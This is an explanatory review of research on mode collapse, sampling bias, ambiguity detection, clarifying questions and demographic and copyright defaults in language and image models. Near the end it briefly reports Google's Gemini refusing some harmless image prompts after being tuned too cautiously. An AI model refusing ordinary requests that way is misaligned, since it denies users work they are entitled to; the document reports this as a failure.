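The defaults were strong. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 17% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Some defaults were particular to one model family, such as "plea", which appeared in 26–53% of poems by Google's Gemma 3 models and in at most 2% of any other model's. Models from different families also shared some defaults. Given the same request for a haiku about incarceration, an OLMo model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model with "Cold steel walls confine".

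But the models also had a large stock of rhymes that they seldom used. Even the model with the fewest produced 9,817 different rhyming pairs, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. The most common 1% of pairs accounted for 31–50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 poems by people. Part of that gap probably comes from the collections' different sizes, because most rhymes in a small collection occur only once, which lowers the share of the most common 1%.

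Matthews and Hamilton call this pattern "laziness", meaning the models can produce varied poems but rarely do. The rhymes are better evidence for this than the rare words, because thousands of valid rhymes are much less likely to appear by accident. A language model gives some probability to every word, so many odd words will turn up by accident in a million poems. Some of the words that only one family used were errors, such as "unwavsystem" for "unwav'ring".

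The researchers also conclude that the models approach human diversity when a prompt is unusual, and advise users to ask for something unusual. The evidence for this is weak. Haiku overlapped about twice as much as couplets, but a couplet is not an unusual request. The study did not compare common subjects with rare ones, or calculate the same overlap score for human poems.

### The same answer two hundred times

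Nobody knows how often a good poem should contain the word "light", so a poem can't show whether a model samples correctly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this problem in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* by stating the distribution in the prompt. In 200 separate calls, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the percentages affected only which option it chose.

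When asked to pick a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability, GPT-4o gave the same number in 94% of calls. Newer models vary a lot. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer 46% of the time, still more than twice the 20% expected from an even distribution, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same number every time.

Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between the actual and intended probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. A model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has an error of ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Across five targets, the plain request had an average error of 0.52. Seven other versions of the request, including one that described GPT-4o's bias and one that included 20 example draws, reduced this to 0.43 at best.

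One of those versions had GPT-4o generate a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. The method is sound, but for the 70/30 target every number it generated lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

By contrast, the average error fell to 0.03 when GPT-4o listed 20 draws in one reply or stated the probabilities. Lists for the same target had nearly the same order each time, so they were not random. The lists probably worked because the model could see its earlier draws as it wrote each new one, whereas each separate call starts afresh. Asking for the probabilities is essentially verbalized sampling.

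In these tests the prompt had already given the probabilities, so repeating them is weak evidence that the model knew them. A survey test provides stronger evidence. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how the American public had answered 100 opinion questions, without telling it the results, and its estimates had an average error of 0.22. When it answered each question as 100 different people, one call at a time, the error of the combined answers was 0.46. In a smaller test, they repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, and GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations. GPT-4o had therefore learned more about the range of opinion than its separate answers showed, though an error of 0.22 is not small.

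### Why temperature can't close the gap

Raising the temperature doesn't restore B, because the model's raw scores, called logits, are too far apart. If A's logit is higher than B's by g, softmax at a temperature of τ gives

odds of A to B = e^(g/τ)

For the 70/30 request, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75. This gives the following results:

| Temperature | Odds of A to B | Share of B |
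|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 million to 1 | almost 0% |
| 2 | 1,600 to 1 | 0.06% |
| 5 | 19 to 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 4.4 to 1 | 19% |
| 17.4 | 2.3 to 1 | 30% |

OpenAI's interface doesn't accept temperatures above 2. A higher limit wouldn't help much, because temperature flattens the probabilities of all the tens of thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary, not just A and B. At 17.4, a token whose logit is 30 below A's would be about 18% as likely as A, so most answers would be nonsense. Two options with different logits become equally likely only at an infinite temperature.

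Stating the target widened the gap, which was 6.5 when the prompt gave no probabilities. Some gaps were smaller. When the target was 50%, 30% and 20%, the two most likely options were 3.75 apart, but correcting even that gap would take a temperature of about 7.

Rewording the request works better than raising the temperature. On the survey questions, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the place of the person's description in the prompt. This cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36. In a test on 13 of the questions, raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the error by only about 15% as much as rewording did. On open questions with no list of options, such as what a person's main news source is, drawing at random from ten paraphrases increased the variety of answers as much as multiplying the number of equally likely answers by about 2.7 would. Changing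 only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. Some of the missing answers were therefore available, but a fixed wording kept leading to the same one.

### What base models show

If post-training suppresses alternatives that the model has already learned, a base model should sample better than its instruction-tuned version. Jang and colleagues found this in all three families they compared, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

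| Family | Average error, base model | Average error, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't good samplers either (each had an error above 0.2 on two of the five targets), and post-training made them worse. In a fourth family, OLMo 2, the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after instruction tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Mistral's developers describe a process with no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the loss can occur without it.

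The comparison in the table has a flaw, because the base models received worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models did not. Jang and colleagues therefore also kept the prompt fixed and changed only the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

weights = base + α × (tuned − base)

Setting α = 0 gives the base model and α = 1 the tuned one. For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.20 at α = 0 to 0.46 at α = 1, and to 0.52 at α = 1.25, which exaggerates the change from tuning. A version of the Qwen2.5 base model with much more pretraining, largely on code, had an error of only 0.17, so further training alone did not cause the increase.

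### Training a model to sample

Post-training can also reduce the error if its objective rewards the right proportions. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that could usually name the distribution a prompt described but not sample from it. For a coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68%.

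Its knowledge was also patchier than GPT-4o's. When Arabi and colleagues asked it to write out the probabilities of the possible outcomes, its answers were about as wrong as its draws. A model can evidently name a distribution without being able to work out the probabilities of its outcomes.

In training, the model gave 64 answers to each prompt, and each answer earned a reward:

reward = 2 × (target probability of this answer − share of the other answers that match it)

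Suppose the target is for 60% of the answers to be Mario, but about 80% are. Each Mario then gets a score of 2 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.4, and each ordinary plumber gets 2 × (0.4 − 0.2) = +0.4. Training makes ordinary plumbers more likely until the shares match the target. Scoring the group as a whole would have no effect, because this kind of training compares the answers within a group, and they would all have the same score.

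Arabi and colleagues then tested the model on 100 targets from five mathematical families that were not in its training. Their error measure subtracts the error that a perfect sampler would show by chance in the same number of draws. They also checked whether training had damaged general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions:

| Method | Median excess error | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Instruction test (IFEval) |
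|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| The reward above | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The new reward worked best and did no measurable harm, but it removed only 36% of the error. It removed 67% on new examples from families the model had trained on, excluding one family with many rare outcomes.

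Arabi and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to a vague request. They trained the model on draws from an urn of coloured balls and on opinion questions from different countries, with the correct probabilities in each prompt. They then removed the probabilities from the test prompts, so the model had to infer them from the contents of the urn or the respondent's country. Its error was still 56–69% lower than before training. The model now used some knowledge that had not affected its answers before, although its score on the knowledge test fell by about two points. However, these tasks had at most six possible answers, while a request for a story has no fixed set.

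### Models that vary too much

The coin that landed on heads too often is an example of too much variety, the opposite of mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* shows that this also happens in more practical tasks. It measures repetition as the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divides the model's probability by the human one. If people choose Mario 60% of the time and the same other plumber 40% of the time, two of their answers match with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that always chose Mario would have a ratio of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. A ratio below 1 means that the model varies more than people do.

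On three large opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models repeated themselves too much, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. The same four models also wrote programs, which were compared by structural similarity instead of exact matches. The two Gemma models varied too little and the two Qwen models too much. Some of the extra variety may have been mistakes, since the models' programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs had all passed their tests.

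Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move a ratio away from 1. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered.

A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give wrong answers. For example, a model that chose Mario 40% of the time and the other plumber 60% of the time would score exactly 1. But the survey answers improved too. Their median total variation distance from the human answers fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11 with all the training data.

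This result doesn't settle whether the models already had the alternatives, because fine-tuning supplied new human data. But the small amount needed suggests they may have. One survey had 376 questions, so 3,000 examples come to about eight answers per question, spread over many demographic groups. That is too few to teach the model each group's opinions from scratch, but it may be enough to teach it how much answers should vary.

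The paper also warns that more data may not remove a gap that comes from the training objective itself, such as one caused by a typicality bias in preference training.

### How far this applies to pictures

An ordinary image generator can't describe a distribution in words, so researchers can't test it in the same way. The nearest equivalent is to compare what it draws by default with what it draws on request. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) did this for four models, using 30 kinds of everyday object and 494 attributes such as colours and materials. By default, the models drew mostly wooden tables and passenger planes. They seldom drew glass tables or military planes unprompted, but could draw them on request.

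The models failed at other requests. All four tended to add blankets to a bed when the prompt said "without blanket", and one struggled to draw convertible cars. But a model may have learned something even if it fails to draw it on request. One model drew birds with closed wings by default but had trouble when the prompt asked for closed wings, so its problem was connecting the words to the picture.

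Teotia and colleagues also compared a model's defaults with its training pictures. Attributes that dominated the pictures tended to dominate the defaults too, with a correlation of 0.85. Wooden tables may therefore be the default mainly because most tables in the data are wooden. But the correlation could still be high if the model exaggerated every imbalance in its data. There were also exceptions, such as flying birds, which were fairly common in the training pictures but which the model rarely drew by default.

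More direct evidence of unused alternatives comes from changing only the random noise from which a picture starts. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, worked with fast image models that often draw nearly identical pictures for the same prompt. They adjusted the starting noise of four pictures at a time to make the results differ. On a measure of visual difference that the method did not directly optimise, SDXL-Turbo's average rose from 0.26 to 0.46, with no loss on an automatic quality score. The average for Flux.1 [schnell] rose from 0.31 to 0.45, and its quality score fell slightly. The models could make the other pictures, but ordinary random noise may almost never lead to them.

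Some fast models, which developers distil from slower ones to save steps, lose most of their variety at the first step. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) describes a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3. When the slower model handled the part of the process that the first step normally covers, the pictures became more varied for 98 of 100 prompts, although the other three steps were unchanged. The later steps could still produce varied pictures, but the first step gave them starting points that were too similar. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) had already proposed a similar combination of models.

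None of these image studies tested famous characters. But image models can draw archaeologists who don't look like Indiana Jones and cartoon mice other than Mickey, and delayed guidance can turn a memorised picture into a new one. This makes it unlikely that Mario appears because a model can't draw other plumbers. Drawing another plumber on request doesn't show how much probability the model gives other plumbers when the prompt says only "video game plumber", so the 40% in the plumber example is still an invented number.

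## Can a model tell that a request is ambiguous, and does asking help?

A model that has learned several ways to fill a gap in a request could ask the user to choose one, but it would first have to detect the gap. The usual way to detect one is to run the same request several times and compare the answers. If they differ, the request probably left something open, and if they agree, it was presumably clear.

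This method can fail when a model has a strong default, because identical answers look like certainty. If a model draws Mario for 60% of "video game plumber" requests, ten pictures will almost never all show him, so the test will reveal that other answers are possible. If it draws him for 95% of requests, all ten pictures will show him in about 60% of tests, and if it draws him for 99%, in about 90% of tests, even though the request is just as vague.

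### Ten programs that agree

Code is well suited to testing the method because researchers can run two programs and compare their behavior. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) used 378 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark that other researchers had altered to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs per task. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same results on all the benchmark's test inputs.

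Vague descriptions increased disagreement by a factor of about 2.8 on average. But for 50–73% of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically. With 25 programs per task, the figure was still 24–62%.

For 23–55% of the underspecified tasks, all the programs agreed and all failed the tests, compared with 10–16% for the original descriptions. Some of these programs may have been reasonable interpretations of the vague description, since the tests came from the original one. But a user who wanted the original behaviour would still get the wrong program without any warning.

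One MBPP task asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types. For the list [4, "pear", 7.5], the largest number is 7.5 and the largest integer is 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote functions that return the largest number, but the tests require the largest integer. Comparing ten programs that all return 7.5 would not reveal the second reading. Even programs that followed different readings would give the same result on [4, "pear", 7], because 7 is both the largest number and the largest integer.

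More samples help, but slowly. If a model produces a different reading 26% of the time, ten programs will all miss it about 5% of the time. It takes about 300 programs to rule out, with 95% confidence, any reading that comes up more than 1% of the time. Richter and Papadakis estimate that generating that many for each of the 378 tasks would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten each.

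Comparing different models may work better than resampling one. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) introduced Orchid, a benchmark with 5,216 ambiguous versions of 1,304 programming tasks. Mitsui (2026) reports in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* that, in the Orchid study, two programs from the same model gave different results on 28% of inputs, compared with 57% for two programs from different models. Using a second model would therefore reveal more gaps in a request, though some of the extra disagreement may come from ordinary mistakes. Defaults that the models share, like the lighthouse in stories, would still go undetected.

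### Why a question can miss the point

Richter and Papadakis also simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini could ask for clarification. It wrote several programs, and if they behaved differently, it asked a question about the difference. A second language model, which had the intended program, answered as the user. This continued until all the programs behaved the same way. On the ambiguous tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four. With the original descriptions, the share was 75.8%.

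But the share of tasks on which the programs all agreed on a wrong reading rose as well:

| Version of the tasks | Agreed and wrong before any question | After one question | At the end | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 23.0% | 37.3% | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| Incomplete | 32.3% | 42.1% | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| Contradictory | 49.7% | 76.5% | 86.2% | 13.8% |

The last two columns add up to 100% because a conversation ended only when the programs agreed, so every task was either consistently right or consistently wrong by the end. The increase therefore means that many disagreements ended in agreement on a wrong reading, not that questions turned correct programs into wrong ones.

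This can happen because the model bases its question on whatever differences appear among the programs. In the list example, suppose half the programs return nothing for a list without numbers and the other half report an error. The model asks which the user prefers, the user answers, and all ten programs now give the same results. But they still return 7.5 instead of 4, and the difference between them, which was the only visible sign that the description was unclear, is gone.

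### Recording a choice as a test

A language model can often find a gap in a request when asked to look for one. Mitsui built 40 small programming tasks, each with one planted gap in its description and two reference programs that fill it differently. When a model reviewed the description, tests and finished program together, it named the gap in only 4 of 30 reviews. When it looked for gaps in the description, it named the planted one in all 30. However, these reviews listed a median of seven points each, and only 17% concerned the planted gap, so deciding which gaps are worth a user's attention is harder than finding them.

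Tests don't reliably reveal these choices either. Of 600 sets of tests that three models generated from the descriptions, 42.7% had no test that could distinguish the two readings.

Mitsui's remedy is to have the model list the gaps in a request and then write two throwaway programs that fill one of those gaps differently. A computer runs both programs to find an input that gives different results. For a function that calculates the volume of a sphere, a radius of −2 makes one program report an error and the other return −33.51. A radius of 3.5 doesn't distinguish the programs because both give the same answer. A person chooses between the two results, and the input and the chosen result become a test for later programs. Mitsui calls this record a decision pin.

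This method doesn't require the model's own answers to conflict. It produced a usable test of the planted gap for 85% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and 90% with GPT-5.5. When the models received the recorded choice, the new programs they wrote followed it on the recorded input in all 210 trials.

A written rule guided the models as well as a pin did if the rule's scope was clear, but the pin has the advantage that a computer can check it. In one case, one rule required preserving the type of number the user supplied, and another required rejecting invalid input. Both models treated 3.5 as invalid and reported an error, although the first rule called for 29.75. Neither model identified the conflict when asked to compare the rules, but running the recorded input exposed it immediately. The study did not measure how much time or effort a person would need to make the choices.

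### When vaguer descriptions improve code

Supplying more detail in advance doesn't always help. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, tested ten models on programming tasks before and after removing one constraint from each description. Removing the constraint lowered the share of correct programs by 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, whose task descriptions are short, but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems.

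LiveCodeBench problems repeat much of their information in examples and format instructions, so a model can often recover what is missing. The net loss on LiveCodeBench is also small because fixes offset many of the failures. For the average model, removing a constraint broke 39 correct programs and fixed 29 incorrect ones, compared with 24 broken and about 5 fixed on HumanEval.

Akli and colleagues think that some words trigger a memorised solution to a different problem. One task asks for the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network with no loops. The correct method doubles the total road length and subtracts the longest path between two cities, which gives 2 × 9 − 7 = 11 for the sample network. The model instead subtracted the longest single road and got 18 − 4 = 14. The model used the correct method when the researchers removed the line that limited road lengths to one billion.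 That line, together with a warning about very large numbers, may have triggered the wrong formula.

In the CopyCat tests, adding words from Mario's captions similarly makes him more likely to appear. Removing the limit on road lengths didn't make the request ambiguous in any way that mattered, because the limit didn't affect which formula was right.

The evidence that particular words mislead models is also weaker than it looks. Each model gave one answer per prompt, and any change of wording can turn a borderline answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In a separate test with vaguer vocabulary, 69 LiveCodeBench problems went from wrong to right in at least two models. Chance alone would produce about 60 such problems if the 411 improvements were spread randomly across all 1,055 problems. Most of the support therefore comes from the researchers' interpretation of individual cases.

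### Measuring how vague an image prompt is

Resampling is harder to apply to pictures, since two pictures can differ in every pixel and still show the same thing. Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether differences between two pictures from the same prompt could separate vague prompts from detailed ones. The vague prompts consisted of "An image of" and the name of something. Across four image models, a vague prompt got a higher uncertainty score than a detailed one 51% of the time on average with one measure of difference and 59% with another, compared with 50% for guessing.

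Their own method, PUNC, needs only one picture. A model that accepts images describes the picture, and a program compares the description with the prompt. The key measure is precision, the share of the description that also appears in the prompt. A picture of Mario made from "video game plumber" would have low precision because the prompt doesn't mention his cap, moustache or overalls. Precision would be low even if every picture showed Mario, so PUNC can detect that the prompt left out these details, while resampling can miss the omission when the model has a strong default.

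PUNC scored 99.99% at separating vague from detailed prompts when the program compared individual words, but 59% when it compared meanings. The higher score probably reflects prompt length, because a few words can't cover a long description, whatever the picture shows. Counting the words in each prompt might have worked about as well. Every picture also adds details that the prompt didn't specify, and PUNC can't identify which of them matter to the user.

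### Agents that ask questions or show their assumptions

Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, built agents at Google DeepMind that try to find out which details matter. Each agent is a language model that talks to the user and writes the final prompt for an image generator. It shows its assumptions in a "belief graph" that the user can edit. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give American food a probability of 9% and a fork 35%. Each entry also has an importance score, so the agent will probably ask about the food before the type of wood.

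These probabilities come from the language model, not the image generator, so the graph might show a range of breakfasts even if the generator would nearly always draw the same one from the short prompt. The agent can avoid that default by naming another breakfast in the detailed prompt it writes.

One version of the agent chose its questions by multiplying importance by entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers. A strong default could also skew this score. If the language model gives Mario a 98% probability, the entropy is only about a seventh of its value for a 60/40 split, so the agent may ask about the background instead. The version that did best in most simulated tests chose questions by following written principles instead of using the graph. These principles included reducing uncertainty and not asking for information it already had.

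In a survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 60% said that incorrect assumptions frustrated them at least occasionally, and 91% thought clarifying questions, a proposed feature, could help. The survey did not test whether they do. In a separate test, people ranked four pictures, three of them from agents, by how close they were to a target. An agent's picture came first about 80% of the time or more, but a random ranking would have put one first 75% of the time.

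*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* tested clarifying questions that users answer by choosing pictures. Someone who wants an icon for a hiking app might choose between pictures of a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. In a study of 128 people making pictures of their own ideas, half used this system and half wrote and revised their own prompts. Those who used the system rated the match with what they wanted 19.8% higher, and reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

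Participants found only about 53% of the questions useful, though, and some wanted to skip questions or go back. They picked one of the offered options 645 times and entered a different answer 31 times, perhaps because the options were good or because typing was more trouble.

In tests with simulated users, the system improved one measure of similarity to the intended picture by 85% for interior design but only 7% for landmarks. The paper suggests that image models have already learned well-known landmarks thoroughly. Asking questions therefore helps little when the user wants the famous building.

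Training can also improve the questions a model asks. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details in each, and rewarded a small language model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. Before training, the model recovered 14.8% of the hidden details without asking anything and 27.7% when it asked one question per hidden detail. After training, it recovered 78.2%.

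The researchers then had 76 people try to recreate photographs with the help of the original or the trained model. In each of 456 rounds, a person wrote a prompt and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15:

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
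| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model saved time and produced closer matches, although people had to read and write more. Its advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions and was not significant at zero or one. The gains in similarity were small for both models, but the first prompts were already detailed, with a median of 74 words. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so they usually had definite answers to the questions, unlike someone with only a vague idea.

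### Asking, showing options or stating an assumption

Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the improvement it should make to the result:

value of asking = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result of the best guess now

If 60% of users want Mario, drawing him without asking succeeds 60% of the time. A question that reveals what the user wants raises that to 100%, a gain of 40 percentage points. If 98% want Mario, the gain is only 2 points, which probably doesn't justify the trouble of answering. Asking is more useful if an unwanted Mario is a worse mistake than an unwanted ordinary plumber.

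These percentages have to describe what users want, not what the model tends to draw. Most people who leave out Mario's name may want someone else, so a model that used its own 98% to estimate what they want would fail to ask when asking was most needed.

A clarifying question takes up the user's time before the model has produced anything. Asking makes most sense when the user knows the answer and a wrong guess would cause serious problems or be hard to spot. For example, if a model guesses how a payroll program should round wages, a mistake might not show until people have been paid.

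Showing options takes more computing, but the user can compare pictures at a glance. This suits people who will recognise what they want but can't yet describe it. The options have to differ in ways that matter to the user, and sampling four times may just give four pictures of Mario. A system could avoid this by first listing the kinds of plumber a user might mean and then drawing one of each. With code, the user may not notice the difference until they see results for an input that each reading handles differently, as in Mitsui's sphere example.

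Stating an assumption gives the user an extra sentence to read, and the user has to make another request if the assumption is wrong. This works well when the default is probably right and easy to change. For example, a programming assistant could provide the sphere function with a note that negative radii cause an error. But if it listed seven assumptions every time, users would probably stop reading them. A note also can't cover a choice that the model didn't detect.

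None of these studies compared all three approaches on the same tasks, so choosing the best one for a given request is still partly guesswork. For an open request such as "write a story", a model can skip all three and vary its answers.

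## Who sets the default, and how it can be changed

Unless a system lets the user choose by asking a clarifying question, it has to use a default that somebody has already set, deliberately or not. For "video game plumber", that somebody could be whoever chose the training pictures, the developer who trained the model, the company that runs the service, or the user who picked the words.

Changing the training data affects every product built on the model, but it is a clumsy way to change one default. CommonCanvas could still draw Spider-Man after training without the studios' artwork. A developer also has to train a new model to see what a change in the data does.

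Developers can also change the defaults without changing the original training data. They can fine-tune a model to give answers in the right proportions, as Arabi and colleagues did, or lower an image model's guidance scale. Changing the scale affects every request, so a setting that produces more varied plumbers may also produce worse pictures of other subjects.

The company that runs an image service can rewrite prompts, block them or check the finished pictures without changing the model, even if another company developed it. That is why DALL-E 3 could give different results in Microsoft Designer and ChatGPT.

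Users have the most precise control, but only over their own requests. Adding "Indian female" to a prompt was enough to get a different archaeologist, and verbalized sampling can produce less typical stories. But users have to notice a default before they can override it, and they may not know that the service has rewritten their prompt.

### Choosing the least original picture

A company that wants fewer famous characters could look for pictures that are unusually distinctive. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, base a measure of distinctiveness on copyright law, which protects highly original works more broadly than standard elements of a genre. They define the originality of a picture c, for a prompt x, as its average distance from other pictures that fit the prompt:

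originality(c | x) = average of d(c, y) over pictures y drawn from p(y | x)

Ideally, the distribution p would describe everything people have made. In practice, a program samples pictures from an image model and scores a picture c by its average distance from those samples. The distance between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine between their vectors. Mickey Mouse should get a high score because he looks unlike most pictures of "a mouse".

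Genericisation uses this score to choose which one of several generated pictures to show the user. It picks the one with the lowest originality, which is the one closest on average to the others. For "a mustachioed character", a few pictures may have Mario's cap and overalls, but most share only the moustache with him, so the system is unlikely to choose one that looks like Mario.

The method works only if Mario is the odd one out. Suppose a system makes 20 pictures of a video game plumber, and k of them show Mario. Two Marios are 0.1 apart, two ordinary plumbers are 0.4 apart, and a Mario and an ordinary plumber are 0.5 apart. The average distances from the other 19 pictures are then

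Mario: [0.1(k − 1) + 0.5(20 − k)] / 19

ordinary plumber: [0.4(19 − k) + 0.5k] / 19

Mario has the lower average once k reaches 5. He can be selected even when he appears in only a quarter of the pictures, because the Marios resemble one another more closely than the ordinary plumbers do. If the model drew him 60% of the time, this system would show him almost every time.

Chiba-Okabe and Su found that, for the prompt "an Italian plumber", a picture of Mario was less original than Stable Diffusion XL's typical output when they measured originality against the model's own samples. They warn that choosing the most generic picture can be counterproductive when most of the samples already show a protected character.

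PREGen changes the prompt before generating any images. GPT-4 rewrites the request to remove the character, then writes 20 variations of the new prompt in four batches of five. Within each batch, it receives its earlier variations so that it can write something different. The image model generates an image from each variation, using a negative prompt that contains the character's name and five associated keywords, and PREGen returns the image with the lowest originality.

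Chiba-Okabe and Su tested PREGen on the 50 CopyCat characters, using both names and descriptions of about 50 words. The table gives the average number of characters that appeared in three runs:

| Model and prompt | No protection | Rewriting and negative prompt | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5, name | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| PixArt-α, name | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, name | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
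| Playground v2.5, description | 13.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| PixArt-α, description | 13.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, description | 13.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

When the prompt was a name, rewriting and the negative prompt removed 83–97% of the characters, and PREGen at least halved the number that remained. When the prompt was a description, PREGen removed at most 1.3 more characters out of 50, which is about as large as the variation between runs.

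PREGen's test was also easier than real use, because the researchers supplied the correct character's name for the negative prompt, and a real service would have to guess it. As in the CopyCat study, rewriting could leave traces of the character in the prompt, such as a red hat with a white "M".

The system makes 20 pictures for every one it shows, though making ten worked about as well. The user also loses some of the requested details. With no protection, Playground v2.5's pictures scored 0.82 out of 1 for matching the user's whole description. The score fell to 0.73 with rewriting and a negative prompt, and to 0.69 with PREGen. Some of that loss is unavoidable when the description is effectively of Mario, but a user who invented a similar plumber would lose details too.

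PREGen makes the default less famous but not necessarily more varied. It replaces a famous exemplar with something close to a prototype, so users who type the same prompt for a plumber may all get much the same ordinary one.

### Defaults about people

Preferring the most average picture is riskier when the pictures show people, because it could reinforce demographic biases, as Chiba-Okabe and Su warn. Suppose 70% of a model's pictures of doctors show men, and two doctors of the same sex always look more alike than a man and a woman do. If the men resemble one another as closely as the women do, the most average of 20 pictures will show whichever sex is in the majority, which means a man about 97% of the time.

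Image models had strong demographic defaults long before PREGen. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion produced stereotyped images of people even when prompts didn't mention race or sex. Its pictures of people at work exaggerated the racial and gender differences between occupations in the United States. Asking for a picture that contradicted the stereotype didn't reliably remove it.

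Those results describe models released in 2022, but later work suggests that the problem persists. In van Noord and Garcia's 2025 study, the word "migrant" always produced people with dark skin. Researchers have made progress in controlling such defaults, though. For example, Zaleska and colleagues used a 2026 method to reduce gender imbalance in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

This kind of control requires someone to choose a mix, and no mix is neutral. If 90% of a country's nurses are women, a system could draw nurses as women 90% of the time to match the workforce, or half the time to avoid suggesting that nursing is a woman's job. The default of a mode-seeking model isn't neutral either, because it draws a woman every time.

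OpenAI's rewriting instructions for DALL-E show how hard it is to put a choice of default into words. Chiba-Okabe and Su print a version adapted from them, which requires the language model to specify a descent and gender for each person and to use all descents with equal probability. The examples of descent are Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. Taken literally, this list would make a third of the people white, because it includes both "Caucasian" and "White", and none of them East Asian.

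The instructions also require choices "grounded in reality", which may conflict with equal probabilities. They make exceptions for memes, the origins of fictional characters and people not visible in the picture, but have no explicit exception for historical scenes. The language model therefore has to infer that a picture of a medieval Norwegian village should not have equal numbers of people of each descent.

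### When the correction went too far

In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a German soldier from 1943 received pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for America's founding fathers produced similar inaccuracies. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and it began to restore the feature that August.

The day after the pause, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, which makes sense when a user asks for a picture of someone walking a dog. But the tuning also affected requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan said users who ask for a Black teacher or a white veterinarian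 should get what they ask for.

A rule for details that the user left open must not override details that the user stated. The system also has to work out what the stated details imply before it varies anything else. The prompt for the 1943 soldier, for example, doesn't mention race, but the nationality and date nearly settle it. A program that looked only for explicit statements would treat race as open.

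Determining which details are really open requires information about the subject, not just the model's probabilities. Suppose a model draws a woman for 98% of requests for a nurse and a man for 98% of requests for a pope. A company may reasonably want more of the nurses to be men, whereas all recognised popes have been men.

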